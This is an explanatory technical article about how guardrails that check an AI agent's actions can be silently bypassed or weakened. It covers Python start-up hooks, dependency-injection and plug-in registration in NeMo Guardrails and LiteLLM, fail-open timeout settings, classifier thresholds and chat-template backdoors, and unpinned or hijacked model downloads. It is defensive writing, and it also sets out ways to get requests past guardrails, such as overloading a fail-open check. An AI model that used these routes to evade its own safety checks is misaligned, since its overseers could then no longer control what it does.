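A tracer that must run first can use a Python feature that runs code before the program's own first line. Whenever Python starts, it loads a standard module called `site`, which searches the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in `.pth`. Most lines in these files name more folders where Python should look for modules. According to the Python documentation's *site* page, Python also executes any line that begins with `import`, for compatibility with older programs. More commands can follow on the same line after a semicolon.

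Such a line runs whenever Python starts in that environment, whether or not the program uses the package. The shop's tracer could start itself this way, although none of the shop's files mentions it. Attackers used the same method in a harmful LiteLLM release in March 2026. `site` also tries to import two modules, `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`, which administrators and users can create to adjust their installation.

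Legitimate software also uses start-up code. Coverage.py, which measures how much of a program's code the tests run, has a `.pth` file. A participant in the Python forum's discussion of *PEP 829* explained that this file lets Coverage.py also measure any further Python processes that the program starts. Another participant found seven `.pth` files on a computer running Fedora Linux and picked out two that execute arbitrary code, one of which belongs to Fedora's crash reporter.

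Starting Python with `-S` turns all of this off, but that is rarely practical because Python also doesn't set up the folder of installed packages, so the refund check couldn't find `amount_tools`. `.pth` files also support editable installs, which let programmers run a package directly from the files they are working on. In the forum thread *Prevent open(2)ing of `.pth` files during startup*, one participant answered a proposal to stop reading the files by saying that editable installs were too popular to drop.

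### What PEP 829 changes

Python's developers had been considering a narrower change for years. In an email, Galindo Salgado (2021) distinguished between ending code execution in `.pth` files and abolishing the files. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed ending only the execution. A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is a formal proposal to change the language or its tools, and an elected Steering Council rules on it. According to *What is PEP 829?* in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, the council accepted PEP 829 on 24 April 2026 for Python 3.15.

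Under the new rules, `.pth` files keep their lines naming folders. A package that wants to run code at start-up puts the name of a function in a separate file ending in `.start`. For the tracer, the file would contain one line:

```
trace_tools.startup:install
```

Python first adds the folders listed in all the `.pth` files. It then imports the module named before the colon and calls the function named after it with no arguments. If the function fails, Python prints the error and continues with the next entry.

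The old `import` lines will disappear gradually. The current Python documentation gives these stages:

| Python version | `import` lines in `.pth` files | `.start` files |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 and earlier | Run | Have no effect |
| 3.15 to 3.17 | Run, unless a `.start` file with the same base name exists | Run |
| 3.18 and 3.19 | Don't run, and Python gives no warning | Run |
| 3.20 | Don't run, and Python gives a warning | Run |

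Python has one main release a year, so the old lines will keep working for three years after 3.15. Warsaw's mid-April draft started the warnings as soon as that period ended. Maintainers objected in the discussion of *PEP 829* that a package supporting both 3.14 and 3.18 would need both the old line and the new file, so its users would see warnings they could do nothing about. The two releases without warnings address this objection.

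Suppose a program uses a guardrail package that wraps the model client from an `import` line in a `.pth` file, and the package's maintainers never add a `.start` file. When the program's owners upgrade to Python 3.18, the line will silently stop running. Unless something else in the program detects that the guardrail is missing, requests will go to the model unchecked, even though the owners changed neither their code nor the package.

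### Is it a security measure?

Warsaw's draft claimed that the change improves the security of Python's start-up. Under the old rules, a scanner has to read each `.pth` file and work out what its `import` lines do. With the change, a scanner can tell from a package's list of files whether it uses this route to run code at start-up, and the code itself is in an ordinary function that existing scanners can examine. The draft also allowed for a future mechanism to let owners choose which packages may run start-up code, but didn't design one.

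Opponents replied that this makes packages easier to inspect but no safer to install. In the discussion of *PEP 829*, one opponent described the improvement as "auditability" and worried that people would wrongly believe installation had become less risky. A harmful package can still name a harmful function in a `.start` file, or run harmful code when a program imports it. Another commenter there, who regularly examines suspicious packages, wrote that moving the code to another file would make no difference to people who do that work, but legitimate users of `.pth` files would have to change their files.

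Supporters thought it unreasonable to reject a partial improvement just because other routes remain. The Steering Council accepted the proposal but agreed with much of the criticism. In its *PEP 829* decision, the council asked for the text to acknowledge that the change does not reduce the threat from a malicious installed package that runs code at start-up. In the council's view, the concrete gain is that anyone can inspect which function a package is set to run.

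The critics are right that a package without a `.start` file isn't necessarily safe to install. The change is more useful to a guardrail owner who worries about accidents. The shop could list the `.start` files on its live server, find `trace_tools.startup:install` and ask why a tracer runs before the refund check. Until it moves to Python 3.18, it would also have to look for old `import` lines. After the move, it would still have to look for code that runs on import.

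Some developers suggested that installers ask users to approve each package that has start-up code. In the forum thread *Idea*, one participant worried that users would see so many of these requests that they would stop reading them.

### Do other languages prevent this?

In Java, a library can't simply assign a new function to another library's method. But Java officially supports changing methods through agents, components that can rewrite classes as the program loads them. Monitoring products use agents for the same reason that Python tools use wrappers. The operator normally names an agent in the command that starts the program, so a reviewer knows where to look. Some agents instead attach to a running program. Since version 21, Java prints a warning when this happens, unless the operator has allowed it.

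Rust makes this kind of change harder. Its compiler resolves most function calls when it builds the program, so the running program has no table of names in which a library could redirect `check_action`. The tracing accident would therefore be very unlikely in Rust. However, a Rust library can still write to the program's memory through code marked `unsafe`, and an application can choose to keep its check in a variable that other code may change. Parsing errors, such as misreading a comma, are also as easy to make in Rust as in Python.

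Python programs often use native libraries, which are written in languages such as C, C++ or Rust and compiled to machine code that the processor runs directly. A native library shares the process's memory and can alter anything in it, including Python's functions. The operating system can also redirect calls between native libraries. On Linux, an environment variable can tell the system to load an extra library first. If that library has a function with the same name as one in another library, many calls to that function will go to the extra library's version. Developers use this to try a different memory manager or look for bugs without rebuilding the program.

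Writing one part of a program in a strict language doesn't protect the interface that other parts use to call it. The solders library is written largely in Rust, but Python programs call it through Python classes. semantic-types wrapped the methods on one of those classes without changing any of the Rust code.

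## How do dependency injection and configuration decide which guardrail runs?

If a program looks up its guardrail while it runs, other code can replace the guardrail without patching anything. Many programs work this way because they use dependency injection, which means that outside code supplies their components. In the shop's current code, `handle` calls `check_action` by name, so a reviewer can see which check runs. With dependency injection, `handle` would only declare that it needs an action filter, and code in another file would supply one.

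The supplier is usually a container, an object that lists which part to provide for each need. Each entry in the list is a binding, and code adds one by registering a part. In plug-in registration, a component registers itself when the program loads its file, so nobody has to add it to a central list. Guardrails are often callbacks, which are functions or objects that a program calls at a set moment, such as before each request to a model.

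This is good design because the shop can change filters without changing the payment code. The shop wants a strict filter in production, but a programmer testing the payment step wants a test stub that approves every refund. With a container, `handle` stays the same in both settings and only the binding differs, so the test doesn't have to patch `check_action` and restore it afterward. If the shop opens a branch in a country with other refund rules, it can register a different filter there.

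### The refund check with a container

A minimal container needs only a few lines:

```python
class Container:
    def __init__(self):
        self.bindings = {}

    def register(self, need, part):
        self.bindings[need] = part

    def get(self, need):
        return self.bindings[need]()

class RefundLimitFilter:
    def check(self, action):
        check_action(action)      # the ten lines from before

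class AllowAllFilter:             # the test stub
    def check(self, action):
        pass
```

The caller now gets its filter from the container:

```python
def handle(action):
    action_filter = container.get("ActionFilter")
    try:
        action_filter.check(action)
    except ActionBlocked as reason:
        return f"Refused: {reason}"
    return tools[action["type"]](action)
```

Suppose the shop's tests share a file, `sample_orders.py`, that creates invented orders. Its last line registers the stub, which saves every test from doing so. Months later, another programmer builds a training page for new staff, needs some invented orders and imports the function that makes them. The import also runs the file's last line, so the following happens on the live server:

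1. The shop's start-up file binds `ActionFilter` to `RefundLimitFilter`.
2. The training page loads and imports `sample_orders.py`, which binds `ActionFilter` to `AllowAllFilter`.
3. A customer asks for 900 dollars, and `handle` gets an `AllowAllFilter` from the container.
4. The stub raises no exception, so `handle` calls the payment tool.

Both filter classes and `handle` are unchanged. The reviewer of the training page saw one new import line with a harmless name. A programmer who inspected `check_action` in the running process would find the original function, unwrapped, because nothing patched it. Making `handle` pay only after it receives `True` protects against the faulty tracer, but it wouldn't help here because a stub written for that design would return `True`.

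The outcome depends on the container's precedence rule, which settles what happens when two parts claim the same binding. The container above keeps the last one. Other rules give other results for the same 900-dollar refund:

| Precedence rule | Strict filter registers first | Stub registers first |
|---|---|---|
| The last registration wins | Shop pays | Shop refuses |
| The first registration wins | Shop refuses | Shop pays |
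| A second registration is an error | Program stops with an error | Program stops with an error |

Containers handle duplicate registrations differently. Microsoft's container for .NET programs supplies the last part registered when a program requests a single one, though it also has a method that registers a part only if no binding exists yet. Since version 2.1, Spring Boot, a Java framework, fails to start by default if two definitions share a name. Stopping with an error is the best rule for a guardrail, because it turns a silent change into a visible failure. A small drawback is that tests that use the stub must then request the replacement explicitly.

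### How NeMo Guardrails finds its checks

In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an "action" is a Python function that a rail can call while handling a request, not something an agent proposes to do, such as issue a refund. In an NVIDIA example, an input rail runs an action named `check_keywords` and refuses to answer if the result is true. The rail contains only the action's name, so the refusal depends on whichever function has that name when a message arrives.

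NVIDIA's *Registering Custom Actions* explains how a function gets a name. In plug-in registration, a programmer marks a function with `@action` in a file called `actions.py` or a folder called `actions`, and the library registers the function when it loads the configuration. A program or the configuration's start-up file, `config.py`, can also call the `register_action` method with any function and any name.

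NVIDIA's reference page *nemoguardrails.actions.action_dispatcher* describes the part of the library that finds and runs actions. `register_action` has an `override` option, on by default, so a later registration replaces an earlier one with the same name. A project could have a carefully reviewed refund check in `actions.py` and run a different function under its name. Turning `override` off in the later call protects the earlier function, but whoever wrote the earlier function can't use the option to prevent a replacement.

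According to the reference page, the library currently treats any Python file as a possible source of actions unless it is named `__init__.py`. A file of test stubs left in the `actions` folder would therefore qualify, and if one of its functions had the same name as a real check, which of the two ran would probably depend on which file the library read last.

In its documentation, NVIDIA recommends registering a check by method call when the program chooses the check at start-up. In the example, the program registers `production_validator` under the name "validate" if a variable is exactly "production", and `dev_validator` under the same name otherwise. An operator who writes "Production" or "prod" gets the development version. NVIDIA doesn't say what either function does, but development checks are often more lenient, so the production check would be a safer fallback.

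Actions can also run on a separate server. The main program sends that server each action's name and inputs, then acts on the answer. NVIDIA says one benefit is easier updates "without redeploying the main service", so a team can change a check without changing the program that relies on it. According to NVIDIA, the server looks for actions in the folder where it is started, so starting it from an old copy of the project would bring back old checks.

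### How LiteLLM finds its checks

LiteLLM is a library, but companies also run it as a gateway, a server that passes requests from many applications to models from different providers. A guardrail on the gateway can cover every application behind it, so a mistake in the guardrail's binding can affect all of them.

The simplest binding is a line of text in the gateway's configuration file. Following the format in LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, the shop could write:

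```yaml
guardrails:
  - guardrail_name: "refund-guard"
    litellm_params:
      guardrail: refund_guard.RefundGuard
      mode: "post_call"
```

The part before the dot names a Python file, and the part after it names a class. LiteLLM creates an object of that class and calls it at the point set by `mode`, here after the model has answered. The object blocks a call by raising an exception. Changing `RefundGuard` to the name of another class in the file changes which guardrail runs. In LiteLLM's instructions for Docker, which runs programs from packaged images, users load the guardrail's file into the running system from the host computer's disk. A scan of the image before release would therefore miss the guardrail.

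The configuration can also contain the guardrail itself. LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* describes an entry that holds a short program in a language close to Python. The program can't import libraries or open files, and it uses only the functions LiteLLM provides, such as searching text for a pattern. This removes most of the dependencies that could alter the check, but it puts the check's logic in a file that many teams treat as settings.

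LiteLLM also loads guardrails from a database, according to its *Guardrails - Quick Start*, and administrators can create and edit them in a web dashboard. According to the guide, editing a guardrail's description "no longer reorders guardrail execution", which implies that correcting a spelling mistake there could change the order in which guardrails ran in earlier versions. That order could determine whether a request was blocked or only had some of its text masked.

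LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* describes how teams can propose their own guardrails, which must run on another server. A developer sends the guardrail's settings to the gateway, and an administrator approves or rejects them in the dashboard. The gateway starts using an approved guardrail immediately. The administrator sees the server's address, the team and other settings, but not the code that will check requests, and the server's owner can change that code after approval.

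LiteLLM designed this kind of connection to avoid code review on its own side. It advertises its *Generic Guardrail API* to companies that sell guardrails as "No PR Needed", meaning that they don't have to propose code to LiteLLM's maintainers and wait for a decision. Suppliers can therefore correct their products quickly, and LiteLLM contains less code written by others. But the maintainers used to review at least the connecting code, and the supplier now has sole control of the judging code.

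### Who can change the binding?

| Route | Who can change it | What a code review shows |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo: `actions.py` or the `actions` folder | Anyone who can change those files on the server | The change, if the files come from the reviewed repository |
| NeMo: `register_action` | Any code in the process that can reach the guardrails object | The call, if it is in the project's own code; nothing, if a dependency makes it |
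| NeMo: separate actions server | Whoever deploys or starts that server | At most the server's address |
| LiteLLM: configuration file | Anyone who can edit the file | The change, if the team keeps the file in its repository |
| LiteLLM: database | Administrators, through the dashboard | Nothing |
| LiteLLM: team guardrail | A team proposes it and an administrator approves it | Nothing |

During an attack, an administrator can use the dashboard to tighten a guardrail in a minute, whereas a change to the repository may need an hour for review and release. The administrator can also loosen the guardrail just as fast, without anyone else's involvement. A team that wants both speed and review could allow dashboard changes in an emergency and require someone to copy them into the reviewed configuration the next day.

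### Known flaws in the loading routes

The "who can change it" column describes the intended rules, which LiteLLM has not always enforced. Before version 1.83.0, the gateway didn't check that a logged-in user had administrator rights before letting them change its configuration, according to *CVE-2026-35029 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026) adds that such a user could make the gateway run code of their choosing. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports attempts to use this flaw from 7 April 2026, and attempts in May to read files that may hold passwords and keys.

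Two other flaws concern guardrails supplied as text. LiteLLM runs this code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate it from the rest of the gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) explains that LiteLLM applied the sandbox when administrators tested a guardrail, but not when they created or updated one for production. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.82.0. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026) reports that code could also escape from the testing sandbox into the gateway's process. The maintainers replaced that sandbox with an existing library, RestrictedPython. The advisory's text gives 1.83.11 as the first fixed version, but its version list gives 1.83.10.

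Both sandbox flaws normally required administrator rights, which makes them less serious. But if a gateway's owners had set no master key, callers without those rights could also exploit the production flaw. None of these advisories reports that anyone used a flaw to change a guardrail's verdicts. They show that permission to edit a guardrail could let someone run any code in the gateway's process, where the keys for the company's model suppliers are usually stored. Companies should therefore give few people permission to edit guardrails.

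When NeMo Guardrails was at version 0.13.0, Snyk's *nemoguardrails vulnerabilities* listed one direct flaw, a directory traversal, which lets someone reach files outside the intended folder. It affected versions before 0.9.1, and Snyk doesn't connect it with the loading of actions. The library has since reached version 0.24.1, so the list is weak evidence of its current state.

### Settings that weaken a guardrail without removing it

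A correctly bound guardrail can still have no effect, because its settings determine which requests it checks and what it is allowed to do about them. In LiteLLM, the `default_on` setting is off by default, so a guardrail runs only when something selects it, usually the application's request. If programmers forget to name the guardrail there, the request goes unchecked. When `default_on` is on, the guardrail runs on every request, even if the application names other guardrails or none.

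Administrators can also select guardrails for a team, a model or an access key. LiteLLM's *Guardrail Policies* describes how to remove a company-wide guardrail for one team. These selections refer to guardrails by name, so an administrator can misspell one. According to LiteLLM, the gateway began rejecting unknown names when an administrator saves them in version 1.111.0. It still accepts an edit that repeats a stored name after somebody has deleted the guardrail, so a team's settings can list a guardrail that no longer exists.

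Other settings limit which traffic a guardrail scans. `stream_scope` can limit it to streamed answers, which the gateway delivers piece by piece while the model writes, or to answers delivered whole. The default covers both. Two more settings can exclude the application's standing instructions and the results of tool calls. If a customer's order notes reached the shop's agent through a tool, the guardrail would not scan those notes when tool results were excluded.

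A guardrail's mode can depend on the program that sends the request. In one LiteLLM example, the guardrail checks requests before the model call for most clients, but only masks text in the logs for Anthropic's command-line coding tool. The gateway recognises the tool by the name the client sends in a header. This is convenient for trusted software inside a company, but it isn't a security boundary because the header doesn't prove which program sent the request.

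An upgrade can also change which text a guardrail reads. Version 1.103.0 of LiteLLM extended its guardrails to scan the standing instructions in requests that use the format for Anthropic's models. Some desktop applications send long instructions with every request, and a strict filter can block these even when the user's own message is harmless. The documented fix is the exclusion setting, but using it returns the scan to roughly its old coverage. A colleague who later reads the configuration will see a deliberate exclusion and may not know that a library update led to it.

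The mode also determines whether the guardrail can block at all. In `logging_only` mode, LiteLLM scans after the call finishes and records what the guardrail would have done. LiteLLM's *XecGuard*, the page for CyCraft's guardrail service, recommends this as a trial before enforcement. The trial is sensible because owners can count false alarms before they affect customers, but the risk is that nobody ends it. If the shop ran its refund check in this mode, the log would show a block for the 900-dollar refund, but the customer would still have the money, as with the faulty tracer.

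Even an enforcing mode may not stop a bad answer. According to LiteLLM, a custom guardrail's ordinary check after the model's answer can block a complete answer but not a streamed one, because the customer has already received every piece by the time the check runs. If the shop's web team turns on streaming so that replies appear sooner, the custom guardrail only keeps records from then on, even though its name, class and mode haven't changed. Many of LiteLLM's built-in guardrails hold back a streamed answer until it passes the check, so a programmer who has used one could easily expect a custom guardrail to do the same.

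LiteLLM handles some faulty settings well. The gateway rejects an invalid `stream_scope` when an administrator enters one. If it finds one at start-up, it logs a warning and applies the guardrail to all traffic, so a typo here leads to more checking.

### What happens when the guardrail itself fails?

Guardrails that run as a network service sometimes answer late or not at all. LiteLLM's documentation for three such services gives different defaults:

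| Service | Setting and its default | If the service doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan Cygnal | `fail_open: true` | The request goes ahead and the log records the failure |
| XecGuard | `block_on_error: true` | The gateway blocks the request |
| Vigil Guard | `unreachable_fallback: fail_closed` | The gateway returns an error |

Gray Swan's service scores each message from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the owner's policy. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the gateway waits 30 seconds by default and treats a time-out or a reply without a usable score, such as one with a score above 1, as a failure. After a failure, the request goes ahead unless the owner has changed the setting. Owners can also set Vigil Guard to fail open, but LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* states that this applies only to failures and doesn't override a decision to block.

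The names of the settings are easy to confuse. The value `true` lets requests through with Gray Swan but stops them with XecGuard, so switching suppliers could reverse the behaviour even if the configuration looked equivalent. If the line is missing, the default applies, and a reviewer may have to know the documentation to tell that a guardrail fails open.

In guardrails supplied as text, the programmer makes the choice, sometimes without noticing. LiteLLM's documentation includes a sample that sends a message to an outside checking service and allows the message if the call fails. A comment in the sample tells the programmer to decide whether that is right. The guardrail as a whole also has a time limit, and when a run exceeds it, LiteLLM fails the request. Two of the samples on the page combine these limits differently:

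| | Limit for the network call | Limit for the whole guardrail | If the service needs 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 10 seconds | 30 seconds (default) | The network call gives up first, and the code allows the message |
| Second sample | 30 seconds (default) | 10 seconds | The guardrail reaches its limit first, and the request fails |

The same slow service leads to opposite results depending on which of the two time limits is shorter. If a colleague raised the second sample's overall limit to 60 seconds to reduce errors, its guardrail would fail open whenever the service took more than 30 seconds.

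### Should a guardrail fail open?

Even a low failure rate adds up on a busy system. Take an invented but plausible case with 1,000,000 calls a day, of which 0.3 per cent reach the guardrail's time limit:

> 1,000,000 × 0.003 = 3,000 unchecked calls a day

If the guardrail checks both the request and the answer, and the failures are independent, 5,991 calls a day miss at least one check. If traffic is spread evenly over the day, a complete outage of the guardrail service leaves about 41,700 calls unchecked per hour.

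The argument for failing open is that it keeps the product available when the guardrail breaks. A guardrail that fails closed adds another way for the whole product to break, and in the example it would turn away 3,000 customers a day. If one call in a thousand is harmful, only about three of those 3,000 should have been blocked. If customers complain that the shop is offline, a manager may also order the guardrail's removal, which would leave every call unchecked. This argument is strong for a chatbot that answers questions about delivery times.

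The estimate of three harmful calls assumes that failures are random. They may not be, because long or unusual messages can take longer to check, which makes a failure more likely, and these are often the messages that most need checking. Anyone who can overload a guardrail that fails open can also get messages past it unchecked. The estimate could therefore be far too low.

Failing closed also does less harm than the argument implies. The gateway can retry the check before refusing a request. If failures were independent, one retry would reduce the 3,000 daily failures to 9, though it would do little in an outage. The shop could also send any refund the guardrail couldn't check to an employee, as it already does with refunds above 500 dollars.

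The choice should therefore depend on what the agent is about to do. If 2 per cent of the shop's calls concern refunds, and they time out as often as the rest, about 60 of the 3,000 failures a day involve money. The shop could fail closed for those 60, which an employee can work through in a morning, and let the other 2,940 through. The refund limit is checked by comparing two numbers inside the shop's own process, without an outside service. That check should almost never time out, so letting it fail closed would disrupt very little.

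## Can a guardrail change when none of its code does?

The shop can enforce the refund limit by comparing two numbers, but it also wants to stop messages that threaten its staff or ask the agent to help with fraud. For that it would use a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples and scores how likely each message is to be harmful. Most of what determines whether a message is stopped is then in data files and settings, some of which may be on another company's computers.

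### How a message becomes a verdict

Suppose the classifier is a small language model trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Each message goes through five steps:

1. Template: the program inserts the message into a standard text that tells the model what to judge and where the message begins and ends.
2. Policy: the program adds a description of what the shop forbids. Llama Guard reads its policy this way, while other models learn a fixed policy in training.
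3. Tokenizer: a separate component splits the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number.
4. Weights: the model uses its weights, the values it learned in training, to compute one raw score for "safe" and one for "unsafe".
5. Threshold: the program turns the raw scores into a probability and blocks the message if the probability reaches a set value.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a platform of this kind, gives the formula for the last step, where z stands for a raw score:

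> p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) ÷ (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If a message scores 1.0 for "safe" and 1.2 for "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.55, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks the message. If a colleague rewords the template and the "unsafe" score drops to 0.9, the probability falls to 0.475 and the message goes through.

| Part | Where it usually is | An innocent change that could alter verdicts |
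|---|---|---|
| Template | A text file downloaded with the model, or the shop's settings | Someone shortens the instructions to save money |
| Policy text | The shop's settings or a dashboard | Someone rewrites "threats" as "serious threats" |
| Tokenizer | Files downloaded with the model | The supplier corrects how it splits accented letters |
| Weights | Large files downloaded with the model | The supplier trains the model on new examples |
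| Threshold | The shop's settings | Someone raises it after complaints about false alarms |

The tokenizer and the weights have to match because the weights were trained on one particular numbering of the pieces of text. With a different numbering, the same weights would in effect process a different message. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes manipulated tokenizers among the supply-chain risks, along with tampered weights and harmful adapters, which are small add-on files that adjust a model's weights.

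Templates can also contain instructions that a program executes each time it calls the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that an altered template could change a model's behaviour while its weights stayed the same, and that the automated scans on the largest model-sharing site did not flag the altered files. This was a laboratory finding about language models in general, but it means that a guardrail's owner needs hashes for the template and tokenizer files as well as the weights.

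### The same five requests at different thresholds

Suppose five requests receive harm scores of 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.91. The guardrail blocks three of them if its threshold is 0.5 but only one if the threshold is 0.8, even though the code, the model and the requests are the same.

| Threshold | Requests blocked | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | OpenGuardrails, "low" |
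| 0.35 | 5 | BanglaVeilGuard, deployment |
| 0.43 | 4 | BanglaVeilGuard, research |
| 0.5 | 3 | OpenGuardrails, "medium" |
| 0.7 | 2 | OpenGuardrails, "high" |
| 0.8 | 1 | Invented |

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for Bangla messages whose classifier comes with two thresholds. Its developers chose 0.43 on a set of 348 examples to balance missed harm against false alarms, and kept 0.35 for owners who want to catch more harm. Their reported experiments on language models use 0.43 unless noted otherwise, so an owner who uses 0.35 has a stricter guardrail than the one in those results. At 0.35, the guardrail stops the first of the five requests because it blocks scores equal to the threshold. A "greater than" comparison would let that request through.

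The OpenGuardrails preset names are easy to misread. By the formula, a threshold of 0.7 blocks the fewest requests of the three presets. But the platform calls the value a sensitivity threshold, so an administrator might choose "high" expecting a stricter guardrail.

A threshold is also specific to one model. Suppose the supplier releases a new model that puts the five requests in the same order but scores them 0.22, 0.31, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.83. At 0.5 the guardrail now blocks two requests instead of three, although the new model ranks them just as well. Real models differ in this way. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how far guard models' stated confidence departs from their actual accuracy. The best of them, LLaDA-Guard, had an average error of 0.0875. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence values were less reliable. An owner who switches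 to a more accurate model should therefore choose the threshold again.

Some scores run in the opposite direction. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses Llama Guard 3 scores that measure safety, so 0.5 or more means safe. If the shop switched to such scores without changing the comparison, the guardrail would block the two mildest requests and let the three worst through. A single test with an obviously harmful message would reveal that mistake. Smaller shifts are harder to notice, partly because scores already vary. The same paper found that Llama Guard's score for an answer changed when the answer was reworded without changing its meaning, and that smaller models varied more.

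### What happens when a program fetches a model by name?

Many companies download their classifier from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. A model there has a two-part name, the owner's and its own, and a program can load it with one line:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("returns-lab/refund-guard")
```

The name refers to a repository, which keeps a history of changes as a code repository does. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) describes changes to documentation, tokenizers and configuration files in these repositories. The program gets the current version unless it specifies a particular one. If the owner uploads new weights on Tuesday, a server that the shop starts on Wednesday may give different verdicts from one that has been running since Monday.

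Version labels are only a rough guide to how much a model has changed. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that the weight files changed in 48 per cent of minor releases. Owners often put each release in a separate repository, which makes the history harder to follow but means that a new release doesn't automatically replace the old one.

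The shop can prevent unannounced changes by pinning, which means naming one fixed revision:

```python
NAME = "returns-lab/refund-guard"
COMMIT = "..."   # the full hash of one commit

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(NAME, revision=COMMIT)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(NAME, revision=COMMIT)
```

The tokenizer needs its own pin because the program loads it separately. If the shop pinned only the model, the program could load a newer tokenizer with the old weights.

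Only a commit hash pins a download to fixed files, because a repository's owner can move a branch or a label to other files. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, therefore has a rule, *B615*, that warns about downloads that specify no revision, `main`, or a label such as `v1.0.0`.

A reviewer sees an update to a pinned model only as a changed line, as with a lock file. The reviewer can't read the weights, so the team has to judge the update by testing it. The pin also doesn't establish who made the model or whether it was sound to begin with. Model signatures address the question of who made the model.

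Pinning also protects against a change of owner. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can re-register the name and upload a different model under it. The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this with abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers. When they deployed the models there, their code ran on both platforms.

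If the owner deletes the account, programs that use the model fail until someone takes over the name, which warns users. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, users may get no warning, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same request fetches the stranger's model. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed.

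A program that requests a particular commit would get an error from the stranger's repository, which doesn't contain that commit. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that experts advise pinning models and storing copies in a trusted place. A pinned model can still disappear if there is no stored copy, and a guardrail that can't load its classifier has to fail open or closed.

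### Model repositories that contain programs

Some models don't work with the standard loading software because their designers invented new components. Their repositories include Python files that define those components, and the program that loads the model runs these files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. The share was 3.20 per cent on OpenCSG and 4.65 per cent on ModelScope, two other model-sharing sites.

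In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the programmer has to allow this code by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then runs with the same permissions as the rest of the program. If the classifier runs in the same process as the refund check, its loading code could replace `check_action` just as the faulty tracer did. A repository with such code is effectively a library, so it needs the same review, pinning and hash checks as `amount_tools`.

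Siddiq and colleagues ran several scanners over the Python files that could execute during loading. Bandit raised at least one warning in 7.70 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78 per cent of the warnings concerned `assert` statements, a minor matter of style in most programs. More relevant here, Bandit warned 3,803 times about unpinned downloads from Hugging Face. So a model that the shop has pinned may itself fetch something unpinned, much like a transitive dependency.

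The tools Hugging Face uses to scan uploads found nothing in the same code. Siddiq and colleagues explain that these tools mainly look for harmful content in saved model files, not in the Python files next to them. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model's loading code is safe.

Saved model files can also be dangerous, because pickle, Python's older format for them, can run code when a program opens the file. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers uses the safer safetensors format whenever the repository includes it. The shop could refuse custom code, which would rule out fewer than 2 per cent of the site's repositories. It could also require safetensors, which would rule out any model whose owner hasn't provided that format.

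The setting that refuses custom code has itself had flaws. GitLab's advisory database describes one that let a model's repository run code without the user's permission, and recommends upgrading Transformers to version 5.3.0 or later. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, credits its discovery to researchers at Pluto. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a second flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which saved a repository's Python file to disk before asking the user for consent. Version 5.3.0 fixed the first flaw but still had the second. A guardrail's protection against unreviewed model code therefore also depends on Transformers being up to date.

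### Hosted moderation services

Instead of running its own classifier, the shop can send each message to a moderation service, which returns a verdict. The provider can replace the model behind the service at any time without changing anything on the shop's computers.

OpenAI's *Moderations* lists both `omni-moderation-latest`, which refers to whichever model is current, and `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, which refers to one dated version. OpenAI's guide uses `omni-moderation-latest` in its sample code. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library uses it by default, according to the library's page *OpenAI Moderation*, so a programmer who doesn't specify a model gets `omni-moderation-latest` without seeing that name in their own code.

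Developers commonly name a language model in their code without fixing its version. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) found this in 381 of 692 open-source projects that use language models (55.06 per cent). Their search tool examines one file at a time, so it can miss a version set in another file, and a manual check found that about one in seven of its warnings of this type was wrong. The figure covers all uses of language models, of which guardrails are a small part.

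New versions are usually better. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a model that was more accurate, especially outside English, and could detect more kinds of harm. OpenAI also recalibrated the scores to reflect more closely how likely a message is to fall into a category, so a customer who had set a threshold of 0.8 on the old scores would have had to choose a new one. Training data alone can make a large difference. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 examples raised an earlier version's result on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

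A customer who pins the dated version gives up these improvements until someone tests the new model and moves the pin. For most guardrails this is worth the trouble, because the customer chooses when the model changes. But the customer has to trust the provider to keep the pinned version unchanged, since a customer can't compute the hash of a model on someone else's computers. Providers also retire old versions eventually.

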